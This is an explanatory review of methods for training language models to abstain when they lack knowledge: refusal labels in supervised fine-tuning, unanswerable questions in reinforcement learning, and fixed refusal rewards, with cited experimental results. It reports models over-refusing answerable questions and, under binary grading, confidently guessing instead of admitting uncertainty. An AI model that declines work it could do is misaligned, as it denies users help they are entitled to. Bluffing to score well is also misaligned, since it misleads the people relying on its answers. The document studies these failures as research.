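# Three baseline ways to train language models to abstain: refusal data, unanswerable questions and fixed refusal rewards

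## What does it mean to teach a language model to abstain?

In work on large language models, abstention means declining to answer a question because the model lacks the knowledge, information or ability to answer it correctly. The simplest form is "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of abstention, also counts replies that express uncertainty or point out what makes a question unanswerable. Researchers often call abstention refusal, but that word is also used for turning down harmful requests, which is a separate behaviour with its own training methods.

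Language models abstain too little by default. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Abstention training tries to replace them with "I don't know", and most of the difficulty is in doing so without changing the model's correct answers.

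### Three reasons to abstain

Sometimes a question has no answer as posed. If an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, even a vet couldn't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues sort such questions into six groups: those whose answer nobody knows, those with a false premise, those that depend on recent events, those that depend on personal viewpoint, those missing a fact, and those where the user's intention is unclear. For mathematics and science, they made their own such questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary test problems.

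In other cases, such as Kalai's birthday, the answer exists but the model does not know it. A developer can't tell this from the wording of the question and has to test the particular model. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question "out of knowledge" if none was correct. This standard is strict, because a single lucky guess is enough for a question to count as known.

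The model also usually fails at some tasks. A competition math problem may contain every fact needed to solve it, and the model may still get it right in only one attempt out of ten. That share of correct attempts is the model's success rate on the question, written *p*. The success rate below which the model should abstain depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and how useful a right one is.

These categories overlap. A question about last month's election has an answer, but an older model could not have seen it, and even a guessed birthday has a success rate of about one in 365. The distinction still matters for training because a missing fact stays missing however good the model becomes, while the model's knowledge and success rates can change as it trains. So an "I don't know" label on a hard problem may be right at the start of training and wrong by the end.

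### How training changes what a model does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a question together with a target answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. For a question *x* and a target made of the word-pieces *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives each piece of the target a high probability, given the question and the pieces before it. If the target is "I don't know", SFT makes those words more probable after that question and, to some degree, after questions that resemble it.

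In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of being given target text to learn from. A program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. When a question has a known solution, the program can compare the model's answer with it, and researchers call the resulting score a checkable or verifiable reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the version that Wei and colleagues use, samples a group of *G* answers to the same question and judges each against the rest. The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

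$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training pushes answers with a positive advantage up and answers with a negative advantage down.

Suppose a group of four responses contains one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", and the program uses a binary reward, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73. The other three each get about −0.58, so training discourages the abstention as strongly as each wrong answer.

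If no answer in the group is correct, every reward is 0 and equals the group mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. Wei and colleagues make the same point by comparing an abstention with a hallucination. A binary reward gives both the same score, so the model isn't trained to prefer either.

Under a binary reward, abstaining on an answerable question never has a positive advantage. The advantage is negative if another answer in the group is correct and zero otherwise. The same is true of a wrong answer, but training sometimes reinforces attempting an answer, because some attempts are correct, and it never reinforces abstaining. When Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, abstention soon fell to nearly zero.

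### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues made the general argument. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess that is right with probability *p* scores *p* on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, scores 1/365 on average. The same is true if errors and abstentions both score −1, because a guess then averages 2*p* − 1, which is more than −1 whenever *p* is above zero.

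Kalai and colleagues show formally that abstaining is never the best response to a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams, and they examined how ten prominent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) treat "I don't know". Nine use binary grading and give it no credit, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

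It is harder to establish whether benchmark scores are the main reason hallucinations persist, because that depends on how developers respond to leaderboards. The arithmetic of binary grading is the same however they respond. When a developer uses the same grading as a training reward, the incentive acts on the model directly.

The argument for always guessing holds only if abstaining scores the same as being wrong. Kalai and colleagues point to exams that don't meet this condition because they deduct marks for errors, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. If wrong answers lose marks or abstentions earn them, abstaining has a higher expected score than guessing when the chance of being right is low enough.

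### Counting what abstention costs

Three numbers describe a model's behaviour on a set of questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The refusal rate is the share on which it abstains. Precision is correct answers divided by all answers given, leaving the abstentions out. (Kirichenko and colleagues use "precision" differently, for the share of abstentions that were appropriate.)

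Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After training, it abstains on 20 of the 100. Each abstention replaces either a wrong answer, which is a gain, or a correct one, which is a loss.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Abstains on 20 at random | 48 | 32 | 20 | 48% | 60% |
| Abstains on 20, mostly where it would be wrong | 58 | 22 | 20 | 58% | 72.5% |

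Random abstention removes correct and wrong answers in their existing proportion, here 12 correct and 8 wrong. Precision stays the same even though there are fewer errors, so the error count alone would misleadingly suggest progress. The model answers fewer questions but is no better at telling which ones it can answer. In the last row, by contrast, the 20 abstentions remove 2 correct answers and 18 wrong ones.

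If a model adds *A* abstentions, and *C* of them replace answers that would have been correct, its precision rises only when *C*/*A* is smaller than its old precision. In the table, abstaining at random gives a *C*/*A* of 12/20, which equals the model's original precision of 60%, so precision stays the same. In the last row, *C*/*A* is 2/20, so precision rises.

Precision can also make a model look better than it is. A model that answers only the ten safest of 100 questions, and gets all ten right, has a precision of 100% but an accuracy of 10%. Correct answers lost to abstention are called over-refusal and must be counted separately. This count assumes that training hasn't changed the model's skill. Accuracy can also drop because the model has become worse at the task, and distinguishing this from over-refusal requires checking what the model would have answered where it abstained.

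### How often current models answer when they should not

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and tested 20 models on them. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of famous unknowns to near zero on a set of medical questions, and larger models did hardly better than small ones.

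Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, often expressing doubt in their working and then giving a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. Both findings fit the incentive account, in which models partly recognise that they should abstain but training hasn't rewarded them for doing so. The findings don't prove that account, and two pairs of models is a small sample. Kirichenko and colleagues also used a small language model to judge which responses were abstentions, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

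Those models, from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, are now old. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) still call abstention on unanswerable questions poor, but they rely on other people's evaluations. There are newer numbers for missing knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It reports how often a model gave a wrong answer when it should have declined, as a share of the questions it failed to get right. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Other leading models have much higher rates. On the previous version of the test, in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so a model can give fewer wrong answers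 without giving fewer right ones.

A low rate is not necessarily good, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The test's net score accounts for this by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. These figures imply that Carbon gets roughly 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, while Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong. Carbon therefore has nine fewer correct answers and seventeen fewer errors. Not all of this gap comes from willingness to abstain, because the models also differ in knowledge, but the trade between correct answers and errors is the same as in the table.

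A model that attempts more questions can also gain as many wrong answers as correct ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 72.6% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. That is about 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, and the two models' net scores were equal. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

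### Three simple strategies

A developer who wants more abstention, in the right places, has three plain options.

- **Refusal data:** the developer puts "I don't know" into the supervised training data as the target answer to chosen questions, usually ones that the model got wrong when tested.
- **Unanswerable questions:** the developer mixes problems with no answer into reinforcement learning and rewards the model for saying that they have none.
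- **A fixed refusal reward:** the developer pays the same constant amount for every abstention, on any question, throughout training.

The three methods use different signals to teach abstention. Refusal data built by testing the model marks what that model didn't know when it was tested. Unanswerable questions mark a defect in the question and don't show the limits of the model's ability. The fixed reward needs no labels for when to abstain, only a check on whether an answer is correct. Because the reward for abstaining is fixed, the model's success rate on each question determines whether answering or abstaining earns more. In theory, this makes it the only one of the three that directly addresses a problem the model solves one time in ten.

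## What does a model learn from refusals in its supervised training data?

Supervised fine-tuning usually gives a model an answer to copy for every question, including questions whose answers it never learned. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that this teaches models to make something up, and proposed putting expressions of ignorance into the training data instead. Most later work on refusal data follows a version of their recipe:

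1. Ask the model every question in a training set that comes with correct answers.
2. Compare the replies with the correct answers and mark the questions the model got wrong.
3. Replace the target answer to each marked question with "I don't know", and leave the other targets alone.
4. Fine-tune the model on the whole set in the ordinary way.

For the third step, Zhang and colleagues preferred to keep the correct answer in every example and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, because replacing an answer removes a fact that the model could have learned. They put the full replacement in an appendix, but later researchers usually test that version under the name R-Tuning.

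In an example from the appendix, a model with ordinary fine-tuning was asked what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in and answered "Music", though he was a physicist. The model fine-tuned on replaced answers responded that it did not know. On a set of short factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on replaced answers answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. The same model with ordinary fine-tuning answered all of the questions and got 67% right.

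Precision therefore rose by 20 points, but correct answers fell from 67% of all questions to 38%. Wrong answers fell from 33% to 6%. The refusal-trained model attempted only 44% of the questions, so the model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data must have correctly answered at least 40% of the questions that the refusal-trained model declined.

Weaker models abstain even more. After training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered fewer than 10% of the questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Before training it got only 27% of them right, so roughly three-quarters of its training targets would have been refusals.

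Zhang and colleagues also tried questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long a made-up animal called the Leogoteo lives. The 13-billion-parameter model trained with replaced answers refused over 99% of these, although its training data contained only answerable questions. However, they used only the unanswerable half of each test, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

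### Where the refusal labels come from

Giving a question a refusal label after one failed attempt is crude, because the model might answer correctly on another attempt. If the model samples its answers at random and gets a question right with probability *p*, the question gets a refusal label with probability 1 − *p*. Under the 256-sample rule of Wei and colleagues, which requires every sample to be wrong, that probability is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁶. For a question the model gets right 10% of the time, the chance of a refusal label drops from 90% to about two in a trillion. At a success rate of 1%, it drops from 99% to 8%.

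The strict rule keeps the answer as the target for almost every question the model can solve. The drawback is that it usually does this even for a question the model gets right once in a hundred attempts, so training encourages the model to answer it. Neither rule depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

A developer can also make labels without knowing the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question and marked the half of the questions on which the replies varied most. This generally ranked correct answers above wrong ones slightly better than their original method. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also moves away from labels based on correctness, which it says can leave a model too cautious or too ready to answer. It builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs instead.

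Copying refusals from a stronger model would save the work of testing, but those refusals mark what the stronger model doesn't know. A smaller student can't answer many of the questions its teacher can, and on those questions the data would train it to state facts it doesn't know. Wei and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch explains why ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised the error rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 61.4% to 78.7%. *KARL* (2026) concludes that refusal labels don't transfer well between models, so each new model needs its own testing.

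In *Defining Boundaries*, Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024) compared targeted refusals with randomly placed ones, using instructions instead of factual questions. They looked for training instructions that a text-only model can't carry out, such as booking a flight, and replaced the responses with refusals. These made up about 7.5% of the data. As a control, they replaced the same share of responses, chosen at random, with refusals.

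| LLaMA2-7b after fine-tuning on | Refused infeasible tasks | Refused feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| Refusals at random | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| Refusals on selected tasks | 73.5% | 8.1% |

Training on random refusals made the model decline more feasible tasks but almost no infeasible ones. Selected refusals had the intended effect, but a judge model then preferred the model's responses to those of a reference model only 44% of the time, down from 55% for the original model. Zhang, Xu and Cai also tried adding new infeasible tasks with refusals without changing the old responses. The model then refused only 17.5% of infeasible tasks, presumably because the original data still included attempts at other such tasks.

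Luo and colleagues looked for the training examples that most affected abstention, using influence functions, which estimate how a slight change in one example's weight would alter a chosen behaviour. In one influential example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the original response compared them confidently. Rewriting the responses to 2.5% of the data as abstentions raised abstention on unanswerable questions in all four models tested, and rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones.

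Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, so the content of the response mattered much more than the example's weight. Rewriting randomly chosen examples also had a more even effect across kinds of question, while rewriting influential examples mostly affected the kinds that Luo and colleagues had used to choose them.

### What the training objective rewards

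Supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate its targets, so the model's abstention rate on a kind of question moves towards the share of such questions that carry a refusal. Suppose the model can't distinguish the questions in some group, and a share *q* of them have refusals as targets. If the model refuses with probability *r*, its average loss on the choice between refusing and answering is

$$-q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r),$$

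which is smallest when *r* = *q*. Whether the model would have answered correctly appears nowhere in this expression. It matters only through the labels, and only if the model can pick up some difference between the questions with refusals and the questions without.

If a developer puts refusals on a random 30% of the training questions, nothing about a question predicts whether it gets a refusal, so *q* is 0.3 for every question. Say the model would otherwise get 60 questions in 100 right. If it samples its replies, choosing each word at random according to its probability, it will abstain on about 30 questions, get 42 right and 28 wrong, so its precision is still 60%.

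The same trained model behaves differently under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable next word. Suppose every refusal starts with "I", which has a probability of 0.3, and the first words of all the possible answers share the remaining 0.7. If the model is sure of its answer, one word gets nearly all of the 0.7 and the model answers, but if the 0.7 is spread over many words, none of them may reach 0.3, and the model then abstains. It switches from abstaining to answering when the most probable of these words has 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of the probability that goes to answers.

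For short factual answers, random labels plus greedy decoding can produce somewhat selective abstention, because the model is more likely to refuse when it is uncertain of the answer. On a mathematics problem, most answers begin with the same few words of working, so "I" would almost never be the most likely first word and the abstention rate would be close to zero. Varying the wording of the refusals also makes them rarer under greedy decoding, because the 0.3 probability is split among different openings.

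Real training is less exact than this calculation. In *Defining Boundaries*, random refusals on about 7.5% of the data raised refusals of feasible tasks by 11 points in one model and 2 points in another. But the calculation shows that an abstention rate measured under one decoding method may not hold under another.

The objective also has no term for the model's own mistakes. The model doesn't generate answers during supervised fine-tuning, so a wrong answer like "Music" is never corrected. Raising the probability of "I don't know" lowers the probability of "Music", but only because probabilities must add up to one, and it lowers the probability of "Physics" for the same reason. Nothing in the training discourages a confident error on a new question that doesn't resemble the refused ones.

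### Why tuned models refuse questions they could answer

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces over-refusal to two conflicts in the data. The first, called a static conflict, occurs when two questions have almost identical internal representations in the model but opposite labels. For example, a model may know where one minor politician was born but not another, so the first question is paired with an answer and the second with a refusal. Training on these conflicting labels leads the model to refuse some questions it can answer.

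To measure this, Zhu and colleagues matched each question that had a refusal label with the most similar question that kept its answer. They counted a conflict if the cosine similarity between the two questions' representations was above a threshold such as 0.97, where 1 means that the representations point in the same direction. Conflicts were common across the models and datasets they tried. They argue that correctness is a poor basis for labels because a tiny change in the representation can flip the top answer from right to wrong, while the model's certainty changes gradually. Choosing examples by certainty as well as correctness reduced the conflicts.

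The second, dynamic conflict arises because refusal labels become outdated as the model trains. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the correct option then rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had started below one half. A refusal label on one of those questions trains the model to decline a question it is getting better at answering.

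The 69% figure probably overstates the problem because it counts any increase, however small, even if the model still doesn't usually get the question right. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce an answer instead of picking a letter, only 12% to 23% of the weak questions improved, depending on how much data was used in the short round of training. Still, the 69% figure shows that labels can become outdated even when the extra training contains no new facts.

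Their remedy, CRaFT, uses the short round of training to find the weak questions on which the model improves, and drops them. Of the remaining questions, it makes a refusal the training answer for those where the model was least certain. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with precision calculated from the published shares of correct and wrong answers. The last test, Natural Questions, consists of real search queries and was not used in training.

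| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Untuned | 66.8% | 33.1% | 67% |
| | Refusals on wrong answers | 63.9% | 21.6% | 75% |
| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | Untuned | 66.8% | 33.2% | 67% |
| | Refusals on wrong answers | 45.4% | 13.2% | 77% |
| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 80% |
| Natural Questions | Untuned | 40.3% | 59.7% | 40% |
| | Refusals on wrong answers | 17.2% | 25.6% | 40% |
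| | CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 41% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a way to reduce over-refusal, but on the first two tests it gives fewer correct answers than the plain recipe. It improves precision by abstaining more often and choosing better when to abstain, which may well be worth having. Both refusal-trained models also learned from data in which four in five examples were refusals, and that proportion alone would push any model that imitates frequencies towards refusing.

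On Natural Questions, the plain recipe removed correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, as random abstention would. But some of the loss of correct answers came from fine-tuning itself, because training on a comparable TriviaQA sample without refusals cut accuracy on Natural Questions to 21.0% and precision to 30%. The refusals may therefore have been somewhat selective, even though fine-tuning had made the model worse at the task.

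### Refusal data as a baseline in TruthRL

As a baseline for their reinforcement learning method, Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with their strict 256-sample labels. They tested the models on CRAG and three other factual benchmarks. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks, again with precision calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
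|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | Prompting only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 27% |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 38% |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieval | Prompting only | 38.6% | 46.5% | 45% |
| | R-Tuning | 37.7% | 35.6% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieval | Prompting only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 41% |
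| | R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 45% |

When the models had no documents to consult, training on refusals cut Qwen's errors by 50 percentage points but also cut its accuracy by more than half. Qwen abstained on 79% of the questions. Its abstentions were selective, since the share of its answers that were correct rose from 27% to 46%. Llama gave fewer correct and fewer wrong answers, and the answers it did give were no more reliable than before, even though the strict labels should have assigned refusals to almost none of the questions it could solve.

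With retrieval, where the system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt, Qwen lost less than one point of accuracy and Llama gained more than two. Wei and colleagues write that refusal data lowers errors with little or no loss of accuracy, which is fair for these results but not for those without documents. The difference is probably because the model can check whether a document contains the answer and learn to connect refusals with documents that don't. When it has to rely on memory, known and unknown questions may look much the same. The reduction in errors was also smaller with retrieval, at 11 points for Qwen and 5 for Llama.

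The result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems well outside the training domain, was more alarming. The model solved 83.0% of the problems with prompting alone. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4%, got 6.4% wrong and abstained on 91.3%.

Wei and colleagues' other baselines suggest that this was partly over-refusal and partly a loss of skill. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG, with no refusals, cut accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3%. Both this method and R-Tuning trained the model directly on final answers, and it seems to have stopped working through problems before answering. A third baseline, trained on the model's own written reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", still solved 79.5% of the problems and abstained on only 0.9%. So the R-Tuned model may have been unable to answer most of these problems in one step, which would make many of its refusals appropriate. Training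 had damaged its skill, and the refusals hid damage that would otherwise have shown up as errors.

R-Tuning can also produce too few refusals. On CRAG questions that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger, the R-Tuned model abstained on 5.8% and got 43.7% wrong, compared with 10.7% and 39.8% with prompting alone. The strict labelling rule probably contributes to this. A model guessing between two options will almost certainly be right at least once in 256 attempts, so these questions hardly ever receive a refusal label, and the model learns to always answer them.

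### When the retrieved documents are no help

Search doesn't always find the right document. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B with ten irrelevant documents in the prompt. They measured over-refusal, the share of questions the model declined among those it could normally answer from memory. The untuned model declined none of these questions without documents and 35.5% with the irrelevant ones. After R-Tuning, it declined 67.8% with the irrelevant documents.

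R-Tuning still raised the share of replies that were correct answers or proper refusals from 29.0% to 45.7%, because the untuned model made so many errors when given irrelevant documents. But the R-Tuned model was worse at ignoring bad documents and somewhat worse at using a good one. When one of the ten documents was useful, the model used it 68% of the time, down from 74% before training.

Zhou and colleagues got a better result by adding irrelevant documents to the training prompts. They still chose an answer or a refusal as the target according to whether the model could answer the question on its own. Over-refusal fell to 27.0%, and 62.0% of replies were correct answers or proper refusals. This makes sense if the model learns refusal from surface cues, since irrelevant text no longer predicts "I don't know" when the training data often pairs it with an answer. However, when a useful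 document was present, this model's over-refusal rate was 17.1%, compared with 6.6% for the R-Tuned model, so the method suits a system whose searches often fail.

### What refusal data does cheaply

Training on refusal data needs no reward function or sampling during training, and it runs on the same software as any other fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), training on 5,000 refusal examples took about nine minutes on one data-centre GPU. Making the labels usually takes more computation, especially if it requires 256 samples per question and a new round of sampling for each model.

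The model may learn to refuse so quickly partly because it already has most of what it needs. Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary question answering, which made it much less willing to admit ignorance. About 60 training updates on refusal data brought the refusals back. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to separate answerable questions from questions with false premises. A probe trained on the original model still worked on the fine-tuned one. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning makes the model worse at expressing its ignorance but leaves its underlying knowledge of that ignorance intact.

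The probe is good evidence that the information survives, at least for questions with false premises. It doesn't show that the model can tell equally well which ordinary facts it has forgotten. The return of refusals is also less reassuring than it looks. On a test of invented concepts, refusal training raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in spotting unanswerable questions, from 35 to 68. But roughly half the questions in that test are unanswerable, so a model that refused every question would score about 67.

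The gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 14 points to 9. Together, these figures imply that the model went from refusing about 10% of the answerable questions to refusing nearly 90%. On another test, of questions with known and unknown answers, both measures improved, so the training did teach the model to distinguish the two to some extent. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found a similar trade-off among several ways of matching training data to a model's knowledge. The version that refused most often refused the most unanswerable questions, but its refusals were the least precise.

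The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Training them to refuse harmful requests first and to say "I don't know" second substantially reduced their general ability and the number of correct answers they gave, while the reverse order preserved both.

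Fine-tuning on refusals reliably makes a model more likely to reply "I don't know", so some developers use it as a first stage. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which deals with questions about images, uses supervised refusals to teach a standard wording. It then applies Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, to favour an honest refusal over a hallucinated answer. This second stage trains the model against wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning does not do. Other developers follow the supervised stage with reinforcement learning, in which a wrong answer can lower the model's reward.

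## What does a model learn from unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning?

Mixing unanswerable questions into reinforcement learning makes it possible to reward a model for saying "I don't know", which ordinary training never does. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports the main experiment on this method, and several later projects reuse its dataset.

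### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song first measured how ordinary training affects refusals. They used four small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two already tuned to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on about 40,000 answerable competition math problems. After each problem, they added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

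Training reduced refusals in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of math word problems with no answer, fell from 30% to 8%. Eleven of the twelve refusal rates after training were below 10%, even though every prompt invited the model to say when it did not know the answer. Shi, Zhao and Song call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

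Other comparisons give similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models and found that the reasoning models were much worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 abstains far less than DeepSeek-V3 and has only modest accuracy on the extra questions it attempts. Both comparisons are less direct than a before-and-after test, because reasoning models differ from their counterparts in more than reinforcement learning.

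Training only on solvable problems doesn't always make models worse at detecting unsolvable ones. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on logic puzzles and competition problems, and tested whether they could identify impossible ones. When the training data contained only solvable problems, a Llama model's detection rate fell from 34.6% to 4.1%, but Qwen3-4B's rose from 38.8% to 62.6%, and Qwen3-1.7B's also rose. Peng and colleagues conclude that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without unsolvable training data, but these results don't support a claim that strong.

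Much of Qwen3-4B's gain came from Game24, a puzzle in which the player must combine some numbers to make 24. Its detection rate on Game24 rose from 17% to 92%. A model that gets better at working through the combinations may also get better at noticing when none of them works. A word problem with a missing fact has no such combinations to check, so the Qwen3-4B result may not carry over to the questions that Shi, Zhao and Song used.

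### Making a math problem unanswerable

To build their dataset, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), Shi, Zhao and Song asked OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite ordinary problems in one of five ways. Their instructions to o3-mini included these examples:

- **Delete a key fact.** Donors pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a run and double for each further one, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race.
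- **Make a key fact vague.** Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20.
- **Add an unrealistic condition.** A machine produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes.
- **Ask about something unrelated.** Three people share 600 marbles, and the question asks how many a fourth person has.
- **Delete the question.** The facts about two sisters' ages remain, but the last sentence is just "How?"

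o3-mini chose whichever method suited the problem, and could decline to rewrite it. The results can be hard to spot. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the erased number must be 7. The rewrite leaves out "beginning with 1". A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. That fits the facts, but so does a list of 35 integers starting at 18 with 21 erased. The model trained with SUM noted that neither the starting number nor the length of the list was known, and replied "I don't know".

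Two authors reviewed a random sample of 300 rewrites and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's correct, against 66.78% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's failures were mostly problems that were still answerable or broken in an obvious way. If the roughly 13% of o3-mini's rewrites that failed were similar, the training data rewards refusal on some problems that have a solution. The reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so even people with relevant expertise often disagreed about whether a problem had an answer.

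Puzzles avoid this difficulty. Peng and colleagues could check every possible expression in a Game24 puzzle, so they could label it answerable or unanswerable with certainty. But few real questions can be settled by exhaustive search.

### A reward that depends on the label

The reward in Shi, Zhao and Song's experiment depends on whether the developer has marked the question as answerable.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
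|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | none exists | 0 | 1 |

The scoring program checks for the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final-answer box. A reply that correctly explains what is missing but puts something else in the box gets no reward.

They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. The model wrote one response to each question, and PPO compared that response's reward with a prediction from a second network instead of with a group average. Each of the 200 training steps used 1,024 responses. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training questions with unanswerable ones.

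The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mix. The first three columns give refusal rates on unanswerable questions from SUM's test set, UMWP, and SelfAware, which contains non-mathematical questions such as where all aliens are located. The last column is the plain average of the published accuracies on five tests of answerable math problems.

| Model | SUM | UMWP | SelfAware | Accuracy on answerable math |
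|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.34 → 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.49 → 0.47 |

Three of the models learned to refuse most of the unanswerable problems but lost two to four points of accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to refuse only 1% of unanswerable math problems, yet it also lost two points. It had the largest drop on any single test, from 0.57 to 0.47 on AMC23, but that test has only 40 problems, so the drop amounts to four problems. A model that refuses so few unanswerable problems is unlikely to refuse many answerable ones, so over-refusal probably doesn't explain its losses. Chance differences between training runs might explain them,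 as might the smaller number of solvable problems in the training data. Both could also account for part of the other models' losses.

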